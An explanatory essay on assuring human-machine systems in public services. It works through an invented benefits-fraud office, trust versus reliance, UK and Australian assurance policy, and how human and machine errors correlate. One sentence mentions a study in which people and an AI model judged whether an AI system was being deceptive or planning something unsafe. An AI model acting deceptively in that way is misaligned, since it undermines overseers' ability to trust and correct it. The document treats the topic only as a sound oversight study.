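# Assuring Human-Machine Systems, Not Only AI Models, and the Role of Trust

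## Models, human-machine systems and what assurance means

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating an AI system and communicating the results so that others can judge whether it is trustworthy enough for a particular use. According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the term comes from accountancy and reached AI after cyber security and quality management had adopted it. Public bodies now apply it to tools their own staff use, such as software that sorts applications or flags cases for closer review. They hope it will earn public confidence, which the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) ties directly to wider adoption of AI.

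In much of this work, a person uses or checks the tool's output before a decision is made. Whether the decision is right then depends on a human-machine system, which consists of the trained AI component (the model), its interface, the people who use or check it, and the procedures they follow. A test of the model measures one part of this system, and a buyer may learn little about the rest from the score.

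### A hypothetical benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office, whose figures are all invented, receives 10,000 claims for housing support each month, of which 200 are fraudulent. A model trained on past claims scores each new claim and flags those with high scores as possible fraud. A caseworker reads the file for each flagged claim and decides whether to stop the payment. A claimant who thinks the decision is wrong can appeal.

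Someone who sets out to test this arrangement has four different things to choose from.

The model is the easiest part to test. The tester runs it on old claims that the office already knows to be fraudulent or honest, and counts how many of each it flags. Suppose it flags 160 of the 200 fraudulent claims and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. The supplier can truthfully advertise that it catches 80% of fraudulent claims and correctly passes 95% of honest ones. But because honest claims are far more common, about three in four flagged claims are honest.

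Ordinary software surrounds the model, such as the feeds from other departments' records and the caseworker's screen. If the feed of new rents arrives a week late, the model scores people on outdated information and flags some of them without good reason. Testing the model on old claims would not reveal this problem, because their records were complete by the time of testing.

Testing the model together with its user requires caseworkers, flagged claims and a record of what the caseworkers decide. Suppose the supplier sells the same model to two offices. Staff in one office have time to read each file, while staff in the other have a backlog and only a few minutes for each.

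| Each month | Careful office | Hurried office |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims that the model flags | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Honest claims that the model flags | 490 of 9,800 | 490 of 9,800 |
| Fraudulent claims that caseworkers stop | 128 | 150 |
| Honest claims that caseworkers stop | 98 | 440 |
| Share of flags that caseworkers override | 65% | 9% |

The model's score is the same in both offices, but the hurried office stops more than four times as many honest claims. It also stops more fraud, so a manager who counted only fraud would prefer it.

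The last test covers the whole service, including appeals. If three in ten of the people whom each office wrongly refuses win their money back, the careful office still leaves about 69 honest claimants without support and the hurried one 308. Testers would also have to find out how long the winners waited and why the others never appealed. This is the hardest of the four tests to do well because appeal statistics leave out people who give up.

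### What the word "system" covers

Official documents divide these levels differently. The UK government guidance of 2024 lists four objects of assurance: training data, models, systems and the "broader operational context". Its example of a model is GPT-4, and its example of a system is ChatGPT, the product through which the public uses the model. The operational context includes the organisation's wider decision-making, the effects on groups and individuals, and the balance of liabilities between users and organisations. This is close to the fourth level of the benefits office, but the guidance does not list the model working with its user as a separate object. It describes appeals as a mitigation, a form of redress that should be simple and effective. An office can only learn whether its appeals process is effective by measuring it.

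*How do we test and assure AI in Government?*, a September 2025 blog post by the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), uses "system" in a narrower sense. It describes testing "the whole AI system (infrastructure, APIs and interfaces)". APIs, or application programming interfaces, let programs exchange data. Under this definition, a tester could check the whole system without involving any caseworkers.

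The post introduces a framework that civil servants from several departments developed together, with Mibin Boban, chair of the Cross-Government Testing Community, as lead author. The framework's own text covers users more fully than the post does. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) defines the system with a longer list that adds integrations, user interfaces and data flows, but still leaves out users. It does recommend trials with users before launch, and one illustrative result is that 90% of them completed the task with the AI's help without errors. The last gate before deployment should leave a team confident that "real users can work with the AI system safely and effectively". The framework also warns that staff who act as a safety backstop may lose the skills they need for that job.

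A department that followed the whole framework would learn a good deal about its caseworkers, while one that worked only from the definition might not. Even the 90% figure lacks a comparison with the same users working without the AI. Departments can also adapt or drop the framework's modules.

Other public bodies include users in their requirements. The Australian Government's *Statement 30*, part of its technical standard for AI in government, requires agencies to validate a system with a diversity of end-users in their operating contexts. Principle 7 of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF)'s *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) goes further and calls for assessing "the performance of the human-AI team, rather than just the device in isolation". The considerations it lists include users' skills, their understanding of the model's limitations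 and the potential for overreliance. These are guiding principles and do not specify how to measure a team's performance.

Practice seems to lag behind such statements. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI in operational use is inherently sociotechnical, meaning that social and technical factors together produce its performance, but that many evaluations look only or mainly at the technical side. The worksheet they designed for describing AI uses, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University, covers both direct users, such as a loan officer, and indirect users, such as the loan applicants whom the output affects. In the benefits office, the caseworker is the direct user and the claimant is the indirect user, so a test that recruits only caseworkers does not show what happens to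 claimants.

### Testing, evaluation and reliability

The UK framework also shows that the terms for different kinds of checks are not settled. Boban uses "testing" for checks on the whole system and "evaluation" for checks on the model. In the same paragraph, he also distinguishes them by role, so that testing generates evidence, evaluation interprets it in context, and assurance gives confidence that the system is safe, fair and accountable. The second distinction is more useful for human-machine systems because it applies at every level. In the hurried office, testing means recording what caseworkers do with flagged claims, and evaluation means judging whether 440 wrongly stopped payments a month is tolerable given the office's purpose.

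Americans usually call these activities "test, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV). Verification means checking whether the builders met their specification, and validation means checking whether the result suits its intended use. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) states that TEVV should provide evidence that a system can meet people's goals while minimising harm. NIST invited comments on the draft until October, including on how to define the terms.

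Assurance adds a recipient, who will use the conclusion. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the UK government's advisory body on data and AI, adopts the five elements of an accountant's assurance engagement. The first is a relationship between three parties: whoever is responsible for the thing under examination, the practitioner who examines it, and the recipient. The other four are an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a stated conclusion. For the benefits office, the parties might be the office, an outside auditor and the board of the government department above it.

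The four levels are different subject matters for assurance, and they can be confused. For example, an auditor may reach a sound conclusion about the model, which the board then reads as a conclusion about the service.

Boban's list of quality attributes defines reliability as stable performance under varying conditions. Testers check it with stress tests, endurance tests and deliberately introduced faults, and the framework's example of a pass is a day without a crash. In a human-machine system, the conditions that vary include the people. A reliable benefits office makes equally good decisions in a quiet week and in the week after a rent rise, with experienced staff and with new ones. But performance can be stable and still poor. The hurried office, for example, might refuse 440 honest claimants every month.

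### Three conditions of trustworthiness

A fuller standard comes from David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that advises the US government. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
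2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people it is designed to work with dependably use it correctly.

The first two conditions share a proviso, which the third removes. A model test usually supplies evidence for the first two at most, but the third can make a large difference. Suppose a tool gives a good result in 95% of the cases where staff use it correctly, and staff use it correctly in 70% of cases. The evidence then supports a good result in about 67% of all cases (0.95 × 0.70). The true figure may be higher, since incorrect use sometimes turns out well, but a test of correct use doesn't measure how much higher.

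Tate's example of a system that fails the third condition is a self-driving car that needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. The car might do everything its designers intended and still be untrustworthy, because people are very bad at monitoring a task they have no part in. He also cites AI tools for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but, in clinical practice, raised costs without improving detection.

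Without the third condition, a supplier could write instructions that hardly anyone can follow and count every failure as misuse. A supplier might object that the condition holds the machine responsible for its customers. The supplier did not create the backlog in the hurried office, and its manual may say plainly that a caseworker must read the file before stopping a payment. This objection has some merit if the question is whom to blame. Tate adds that much of how people and machine interact is fixed in hardware and software at the design stage, and that later changes to training or the interface generally cannot repair it.

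Trustworthiness is therefore a property of a model together with the people who use it. The model in the benefits example could be trustworthy in the careful office and untrustworthy in the hurried one, with no change to its code.

### Trust, reliance and authorisation

Trust is an attitude, and CDEI names two ways people can get it wrong. Misplaced trust is trust in something untrustworthy, which exposes people to risk. Unjustified mistrust is a refusal to trust something trustworthy, which deprives them of the benefit of a good tool. CDEI calls trust justified when it coincides with trustworthiness, but this condition seems too weak. A claimant who trusts a careful office because its letters look official is right, but not for a good reason. Justified trust has to rest on adequate evidence, which is why CDEI gives assurance two problems to solve: finding out whether a system is trustworthy,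 and getting the findings to people in a form they can use.

Tate rejects the common advice to "build in" trust. Trust depends on the people who do the trusting and on what they see, hear and get used to, so designers can't build it in alone, as a watchmaker can build accuracy into a watch. It takes deliberate work beyond design and testing. An explanation that helps a caseworker use a score sensibly will rarely satisfy a regulator or reassure a claimant.

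Reliance is whether people accept, check or override an output. It may not match what they say they feel about the system. A caseworker may call the model useless in a staff survey and still stop every payment it flags when forty files are left at the end of the day. Tate's "operator trust" falls between stated feelings and behaviour, because he uses it to mean a person's propensity to rely on the system in various circumstances.

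Reliance is easier to measure than an attitude because it leaves records, but the records need interpreting. Boban suggests tracking the override rate, the percentage of the AI's decisions that staff reverse, and notes that a high rate may point to a lack of trust or a poor model. The rate means little without knowing how often the machine was right. In the invented figures, 75% of the flags are wrong, so staff with perfect judgement would override 75% of them. The careful office overrides 65% and the hurried one 9%. The careful office is much nearer the ideal, though its override rate alone could suggest a problem. The hurried office's low rate is a likely sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

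Even a trustworthy system that its users rely on sensibly may lack assurance in Tate's sense. He calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise a specified use. This depends on whose confidence the decision requires, how much confidence the risks and benefits require, and how much the evidence supports. Tate compares the present state of AI to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. A trustworthy system can go unused because nobody can show that it is trustworthy, and authorities who will not wait can deploy a system without anyone knowing whether it is trustworthy.

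The "specified use" in Tate's definition limits what any approval covers. Evidence that the model sorts claims into a sensible order for review might convince the department's board that caseworkers should use it for that purpose. That evidence would give the board no reason to let the office stop payments based only on a flag, and little reason to approve the model for an office with half the staff. Tate recommends that whoever seeks approval set out the argument and evidence for each use in an assurance case. For the benefits model, that would include evidence on the third condition, which the supplier cannot gather without the office's caseworkers.

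## Why public bodies treat assurance as a way to earn trust

The board that authorises a benefits model needs assurance to make its decision, but ministers usually have a larger audience in mind. When the UK government launched an expert consortium on AI assurance in June 2026, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that people need to be able to trust AI if they are to benefit from it. He said assurance would be "a massive part" of the effort, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. The argument is plausible, but it combines several claims that need separate evidence.

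### From evidence to adoption

In its 2021 roadmap, CDEI argued that buyers, users and people affected by an AI system usually cannot check its supplier's claims, because they lack the information or expertise. Assurance, often from an independent third party, is meant to fill this gap so that people can trust the systems that deserve it. That trust leads to adoption, since organisations and consumers hold back from technology they distrust.

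CDEI wants outsiders involved because suppliers have a commercial interest in the result of an assessment. It also argues that trust is justified only if the people receiving the assurance agree with the criteria, so an auditor and a supplier cannot decide the criteria on their own. This condition is hard for a benefits office to meet, because its board might accept a criterion about money saved, while claimants would care more about how many honest people lose their payments.

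In CDEI's scheme, developers use evidence to convince executives that a system is trustworthy, executives convince boards and staff, and frontline users explain the system to the people it affects. A caseworker in the hurried office would therefore have to reassure claimants about a tool that the caseworker has no time to check. CDEI says that affected individuals need to understand enough to exercise their rights. But it gives them no role in showing whether the system is trustworthy, even though a successful appeal is direct evidence that something went wrong.

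By 2024, ministers also valued assurance as an industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned an economic analysis of the market and published the results in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). The analysts counted 524 firms with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of their output minus the cost of what they buy in). Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, while 225 were AI developers. The UK government repeated the figure of 524 in its September 2025 roadmap and acknowledged that independent third parties make up a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap's introduction also gives a count of 161 assurance firms, without explaining the difference.

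The projection for assurance sales in 2035 rose from £6.53 billion in the 2024 report to £18.8 billion in the roadmap. The lower figure extends the market's recent growth, and the higher one assumes that the barriers to widespread AI adoption come down. They imply growth of roughly 18% and 30% a year from 2024. DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product", meaning that organisations buy more of it as they use more AI. CDEI's chain runs the other way, from assurance to adoption. Both may be true, but if AI adoption increases assurance sales, a growing market is weak evidence that assurance has persuaded anybody to trust AI.

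DSIT found that most buyers currently want assurance to protect their reputations. This is another reason for caution, because CDEI warned in 2021 that firms with this motive might commission only flattering checks, a practice it called "ethics washing".

DSIT's evidence about the public comes from focus groups with 35 people. Participants did not always want to understand assurance in depth, and wanted detail only about high-risk uses. To judge a technology, they looked for familiar brands, word of mouth, and certificates or kitemarks (quality marks found on British products). The focus groups can show how people reason about trust, but they are too small to show how common that reasoning is. The 2025 roadmap similarly states that who assures a product matters to the public as much as how they do it.

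The government considered certifying individual assurers, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms, and decided to start with the individuals by building a profession. The roadmap did not cover certification of AI products, so it does not provide the mark on the product that members of the focus groups looked for.

The government had good reasons to begin with the assurers. According to the roadmap, customers cannot easily tell how good existing AI assurance certifications are, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues any of them. The government also cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, so certification by an assurer who uses such a tool might make matters worse.

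Limited access to systems also weakens assurance. Assurers told the government that they struggle to get information about the systems they examine, since firms fear losing trade secrets or may not see the risks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even the AI Security Institute, which evaluates the most advanced models for the UK government, has no legal power to make companies share them. If suppliers can refuse access, outsiders will learn less about the ones with something to hide.

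### What the UK has delivered

The roadmap promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with applications opening in spring 2026. The fund's largest visible result is the Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to help firms build and validate tools for testing AI. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, will run the centre. NPL announced it on 29 January 2026 and called it a cornerstone of the fund. The award notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), puts the contract at £10.5 million before tax for the four years to March 2030 and shows that DSIT awarded it directly to NPL. If the whole contract counts against the fund, about £500,000 remains for anyone else. In September 2026, the trade association techUK was still discussing, in *One year on* (2026), what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

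BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium that Narayan launched, which has an initial term of one year. Its members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's three tasks: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurers need. In September 2026, techUK said work on all three was under way but that the sector still had no agreed competency framework or professional body. In December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* called delivery of the roadmap "well underway".

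Fifteen months after the roadmap, the UK has institutions that may improve the evidence, but none of the three tasks includes finding out whether better evidence changes what citizens believe.

The UK government has gone into more detail for its own services in *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model for departments. It includes the slogan "Trust cannot be asserted. It has to be evidenced." Under its scoring scheme, a team that says only "We have tested this" gets one point out of four. To get all four, a team needs test results, a control with a named owner, and a plan for revising it.

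The model's procedure has four parts, called Evaluate, Evidence, Validate and Trust. A service meets the Trust part when the department's staff have defined the workflow from end to end, put monitoring in place and published information about the system. These are sensible requirements, but a department could meet all of them without asking any claimants what they think.

The amount of checking depends on a service's risk tier. Benefits triage is an example in the third of four tiers, which requires formal validation and a defined route of appeal. Independent assurance and external audit become standard only in the fourth, which covers decisions with legal consequences and vulnerable groups. The benefits office could fit either tier, because its model only sorts claims but its caseworkers stop payments to people who may be vulnerable. The service's owner is accountable for choosing the tier,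 so the decision about an outside audit may fall to the person with the most to lose from it.

### Australia's version

Federal, state and territory governments jointly wrote Australia's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). In it, ministers similarly wrote that public confidence and trust is essential if governments are to use AI fully, and cited a 2023 government report that found trust in AI to be low. The framework concerns the governments' own conduct and commits them to being "exemplars", whereas the British roadmap is mainly about helping an industry grow.

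The framework has five "cornerstones": governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. They are more concrete about staff and suppliers than the British roadmap. Leaders should give staff the means to use judgement about AI outputs and to explain outcomes that AI has influenced. Buyers should consider whether a vendor can support a review after an incident or a complaint. In the benefits example, the buyer could ask before signing the contract whether the supplier will help reconstruct why the model flagged a particular claimant.

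Governments should also consider guidance on when assurance applies. One suggested trigger is that users or the public believe a project uses AI. A service with no AI could therefore go through AI assurance because people mistakenly think it uses AI. This makes sense if assurance is meant to answer public concern as well as find faults in models.

Australia relies much less on outsiders. Its framework recommends self-assessment and gives the example of New South Wales, which in 2022 became the first government in the world to make an AI assurance framework mandatory. For high-risk settings, it advises governments to "consider" internal or external review bodies. Self-assessment costs little and reaches many projects, and the people who run a service know it best. But CDEI thought self-assessment was least able to justify trust when the assessor has an interest in the result, as a department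 that has announced a new system usually does.

### Why accuracy is not enough for a public body

Much of this policy borrows the idea of adoption from consumer markets, where customers who distrust a shop can buy elsewhere, so the shop has a reason to earn their trust. A benefits claimant has no other office to go to, and the department adopts the AI on their behalf. The claimant will probably keep claiming whatever they think of the AI, but distrust can lead people to give up claims they are entitled to, withhold information or take the department to court.

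The office can also take money away from people without their agreement. The hurried office in the earlier example decides about 95% of the 10,000 claims correctly, but that does not justify stopping payments to 440 honest people each month. An office that never stopped a payment would be right 98% of the time, because so few claims are fraudulent. Those 440 people are owed a reason they can dispute. Without one, neither a claimant nor a tribunal can tell a correct refusal from a mistaken one.

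Australia had learned this from its Robodebt scheme before it wrote its framework. The scheme used simple automation, not machine learning, to estimate welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income. People whose earnings varied appeared to owe money and had to find old payslips to prove otherwise. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people. The averaging was unreliable, but a more accurate calculation alone would not have fixed a scheme that made people disprove debts the government had not established.

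### Whose trust?

So far, "trust" has covered claimants, ministers, buyers and staff. Tate thinks this looseness does real damage, because each group needs something different. He takes an American policy paper that calls for testing to "build trust" with both commanders and operators, and argues that the word conceals two separate needs. He then adds Congress and the public. The same division fits the benefits office:

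| Audience in Tate's military example | What the military needs from them | Counterpart in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Commander or purchasing official | Enough justified confidence to authorise use | The department's board |
| Operator | Appropriate reliance on the system | The caseworker |
| Congress | Agreement to pay for it | The ministry that sets the budget |
| Public | Belief that it serves its purpose within ethical limits | Claimants and taxpayers |

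Test results serve the board well, but caseworkers also need a usable screen, training and enough time. Earning one group's trust may even make it harder to earn another's. For example, staff who rely heavily on the model may please a manager but alarm claimants.

Tate illustrates evidence aimed at the public with the return of the Boeing 737 Max, which regulators had grounded after two crashes. American Airlines publicised that its first flight carried the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Regulators had no use for this information, but passengers might reasonably consider it, since it suggested that people close to the decision trusted the aircraft. The example also shows that information can persuade people without being good evidence, because the passenger list would have been just as reassuring if the repair had been poor.

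Tate's objection to "building in" trust also applies to transparency, a word that suggests everyone sees the same thing. A claimant may need both the facts behind a decision and someone to acknowledge that it is frightening. A public body that publishes one technical summary for everyone probably meets only the regulator's needs.

### Objections to trust as a goal

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018) that the goal should be well-placed trust, not trust in itself, since a swindler's victims already trust too much. People need a way to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, and institutions can help by being trustworthy and offering evidence that others can assess. She also doubts surveys that report a collapse of trust, because people who tell pollsters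 they distrust a profession often go on relying on it.

CDEI could reply that it agrees, since its goal is justified trust and it counts misplaced trust as a failure. But O'Neill's objection still applies to how governments talk and what they count. If a minister judges assurance by adoption rates or market size, misplaced trust will look like success. A better test would be whether people trust the careful office more than the hurried one.

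Other philosophers think AI is the wrong kind of thing to trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance on the grounds that someone we trust can betray us, while a thing we rely on can only disappoint us. Mark Ryan applies this kind of distinction to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020) and concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no emotions and cannot be held responsible. Engineers may answer that they use "trust" in a weaker sense, which does no harm if everyone understands it. The distinction is still useful for a public service, because when a claimant's payment stops without cause, the office, rather than the AI, has let the claimant down and owes an explanation.

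In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), Bran Knowles and John Richards observe that research on trusted AI mostly concerns users who knowingly deal with a particular system. Members of the public meet AI in many places, often unknowingly, and cannot form a view of each system. Their trust depends on whether they believe that someone with authority sets and enforces rules for AI. On this account, documentation about a model matters chiefly because outside auditors can use it, and few citizens will ever need to read it. Air travel is similar, since few passengers know anything about the aircraft's certificates.

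This helps explain the focus groups' interest in kitemarks. Relying on a mark can be reasonable if the body behind it is competent and willing to refuse it. But a respected institution can also make a bad system seem trustworthy. Evidence about individual systems is still necessary, if only so that the institution deserves its reputation.

The European Union has tried to supply such an institution through its AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* that the EU has wrongly treated trustworthiness and acceptable risk as the same thing. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, they call the Act's view of trust simplistic and doubt that the law can engineer citizens' trust. A regulator might accept a system that wrongly stops one honest claim in a hundred because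 of the fraud it prevents. A claimant could understand that judgement and still distrust the office, perhaps because it lied in the past or because the same people are refused each time.

A defender of the Act can say that regulators have to check something and can check risks more easily than attitudes. This is a fair defence of the law's content, but a weaker reason to present the law as a source of trust.

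*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, challenges the value of assurance. It describes the spread of auditing through British public life from the 1980s and calls much of it a ritual of verification. Auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls rather than the work itself. The organisation then learns to produce records that are easy to audit, and people take comfort from the result.

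In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about Australia's federal government, examined the Robodebt scheme and reported on how the department ran it, but did not decide whether it was lawful. Ministers and officials then cited the report to defend the scheme, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme described in 2023.

CDEI concedes part of Power's case. It cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the credit agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008, and it warns that organisations may offer explanations that only reassure. It recommends checking outcomes as well as processes. In the hurried office, a process audit might confirm that a caseworker had signed off every stopped payment, and the office would pass. Going by the earlier figures, an auditor who reopened 50 of those cases at random would find about 37 honest claimants. Power's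 criticism has much less force against an audit that can uncover such mistakes.

### Do labels and audits change what people think?

Experiments give mixed results on whether assurance leads people to trust and use AI. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and then surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. A label showing that an AI system had passed an audit significantly raised both trust and willingness to use the system, and the effect was larger in high-stakes scenarios than in low-stakes ones. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that it was harder to address worries about how well the model performs, which are the main concern for someone who might lose a payment by mistake.

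*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study (its plan was fixed in advance), found that seals generally did not affect participants' trust in an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the issuing institution. This is consistent with Knowles and Richards's argument and with the 2025 roadmap's remark about who does the assuring. Participants said they most wanted seals that verify the system itself, although they understood these seals least.

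The evidence closest to public services is more discouraging. *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?* (Kleizen, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2023) reports two online survey experiments about government AI projects. Participants were told about measures such as legal compliance, human involvement, protection against discrimination and technical robustness. This had little or no effect on their trust in the projects or support for them. People's existing trust in government, trust in AI and worries about privacy were much better predictors.

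The result suggests that a public body can't expect a certificate to quickly repair a poor reputation. A department might do better to correct its mistakes promptly and let claimants see that it does. The result does not show that assurance is useless, though, because a short description in a survey is a poor substitute for years of dealing with an office.

These studies also measure how much people trust, but not whether that trust is justified, which CDEI wants to know too. If the careful and hurried offices displayed the same seal, claimants might trust both a little more, though the hurried office would not deserve it. To test for justified trust, researchers would give people evidence about a good service and a poor one and check whether they could tell which was which.

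## How human and machine errors combine

Judging whether claimants are right to trust a benefits office requires knowing how often the office makes mistakes. Sometimes the only figures available are the model's error rate and the error rate of staff working without it. Reliability engineers have long tried to predict how often a system will fail from how often its parts fail, and their work shows why these two figures are not enough.

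### Why multiplying two error rates goes wrong

The obvious way to estimate how often a human and a machine will both miss a hazard is to multiply their miss rates. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, does this to argue against a benchmark whose developers judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because none got more than 70% of its hazard questions right. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, their miss rates are 20% and 30%, which gives a 6% chance that both miss the same hazard. On this calculation, a mediocre assistant cuts missed hazards by more than two thirds.

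The multiplication is valid only if the researcher and the assistant miss hazards independently. Suppose a fifth of hazards are hard to spot. The researcher misses 10% of the easy hazards and 60% of the hard ones, and the assistant misses 20% and 70%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%. But the hazards that both miss make up 2% of the easy ones and 42% of the hard ones, or 10% of all hazards (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.42).

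The extra four percentage points are the covariance of the two miss rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together from case to case:

P(both miss) = P(human misses) × P(machine misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both people and the machine, and negative when the machine does best on the cases that people find hardest. If the covariance is unknown, miss rates of 20% and 30% imply only that between 0% and 20% of hazards will get past both.

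Software engineers ran into this problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the evidence and concluded that nobody could safely assume the versions failed independently. Teams that work separately may still make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

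People and AI systems also tend to fail on the same cases. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, analysed a British trial of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) to help a human reader decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Fifty readers judged 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with the marks and once without. More recently, *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared AI software with radiologists on 454 cancers. Outside medicine, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 questions to a current AI model and to committees of three people. Some of the questions asked whether an AI system was being deceptive or planning something unsafe.

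| Source | Human wrong | Machine wrong | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | 24.7% | 25.0% | 6.2% | 14.3% |
| *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* | 46.5% | 40.3% | 18.7% | 31.9% |
| Shi and colleagues | 37.5% | 34.7% | 13.0% | 22.0% |

In each case, multiplying the human and machine error rates would have greatly understated how often both were wrong. The error rates are not typical of everyday work, partly because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes.

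Radpour's broader argument holds up better than the arithmetic. In the hypothetical laboratory, the assistant still halves the share of missed hazards if the researcher acts on its warnings and stays as alert as before. Radpour acknowledges that the benefit depends on people heeding the assistant and on their errors being only weakly correlated with its errors. There is some evidence that people and machines fail differently. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between those of two AI models, so a person was a more useful second opinion than another AI.

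The overlap between human and machine errors also depends on the tool, so a buyer can't take the covariance from a study of a different product. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which an AI system and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed.

### A model of the person and the machine together

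People may work differently when they have a machine's help, so knowing the covariance does not solve the problem. In a small study of chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%. A calculation that used the 2.7% would badly understate how often radiologists miss abnormalities that the AI has also missed.

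Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) met this difficulty when they studied the mammogram software in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. In their first model, a cancer was missed if neither the software nor the reader noticed it, or if the reader noticed it but misjudged it. They dropped this model because readers may not notice and judge in separate steps, and because the software's marks might affect both. Their second model makes no assumption about how the software influences the reader.

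It considers only women who have cancer, so a failure is always a missed cancer. The machine fails if it does not mark the cancer, and the system fails if the reader does not recall the woman. The derivation has three steps, in which the upright bar means "given that":

1. The machine is either right or wrong about each cancer, so the reader's failures fall into two groups: P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | machine right) × P(machine right) + P(reader fails | machine wrong) × P(machine wrong).
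2. Since P(machine right) is 1 − P(machine wrong), the formula simplifies to P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | machine right) + P(machine wrong) × t. Here t is P(reader fails | machine wrong) − P(reader fails | machine right).
3. These probabilities differ between easy and hard cases, so the analyst works out the formula for each class of cases, multiplies each result by that class's share of all cases, and adds them up.

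The shares in the third step make up the demand profile, the mix of cases that a system receives in a particular setting. If t is 0, the reader fails equally often whether the machine is right or wrong, and if t is 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is.

Strigini and colleagues illustrated the model with numbers that they made up but considered realistic in scale:

| Class of cancer | Share in the field | Machine misses | Reader misses when machine is right | Reader misses when machine is wrong | t |
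|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% | 0.04 |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% | 0.50 |

The system misses 14.3% of easy cancers (0.14 + 0.07 × 0.04) and 60.5% of difficult ones (0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50). Weighted by their shares in the field, it misses 18.9% of all cancers. In a trial where a fifth of the cancers were difficult, the same machine and readers would miss 23.5%. Applying the trial's figure to the field would therefore overestimate the miss rate, even if the trial had no flaws.

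Now suppose that the designers can cut the machine's misses tenfold, but only for one class of cancer. The first column of figures below, worked out from the same numbers, is what a test of the machine alone would measure:

| Version of the machine | Cancers the machine misses | Cancers the system misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Tenfold fewer misses on easy cancers | 4.7% | 18.7% |
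| Tenfold fewer misses on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 17.1% |
| Perfect | 0% | 16.6% |

The version with fewer misses on easy cancers barely reduces the system's misses, because readers find most of those cancers whether the machine marks them or not. The version that is better on difficult cancers reduces them about eight times as much. A buyer who compared only the machines would choose the first version.

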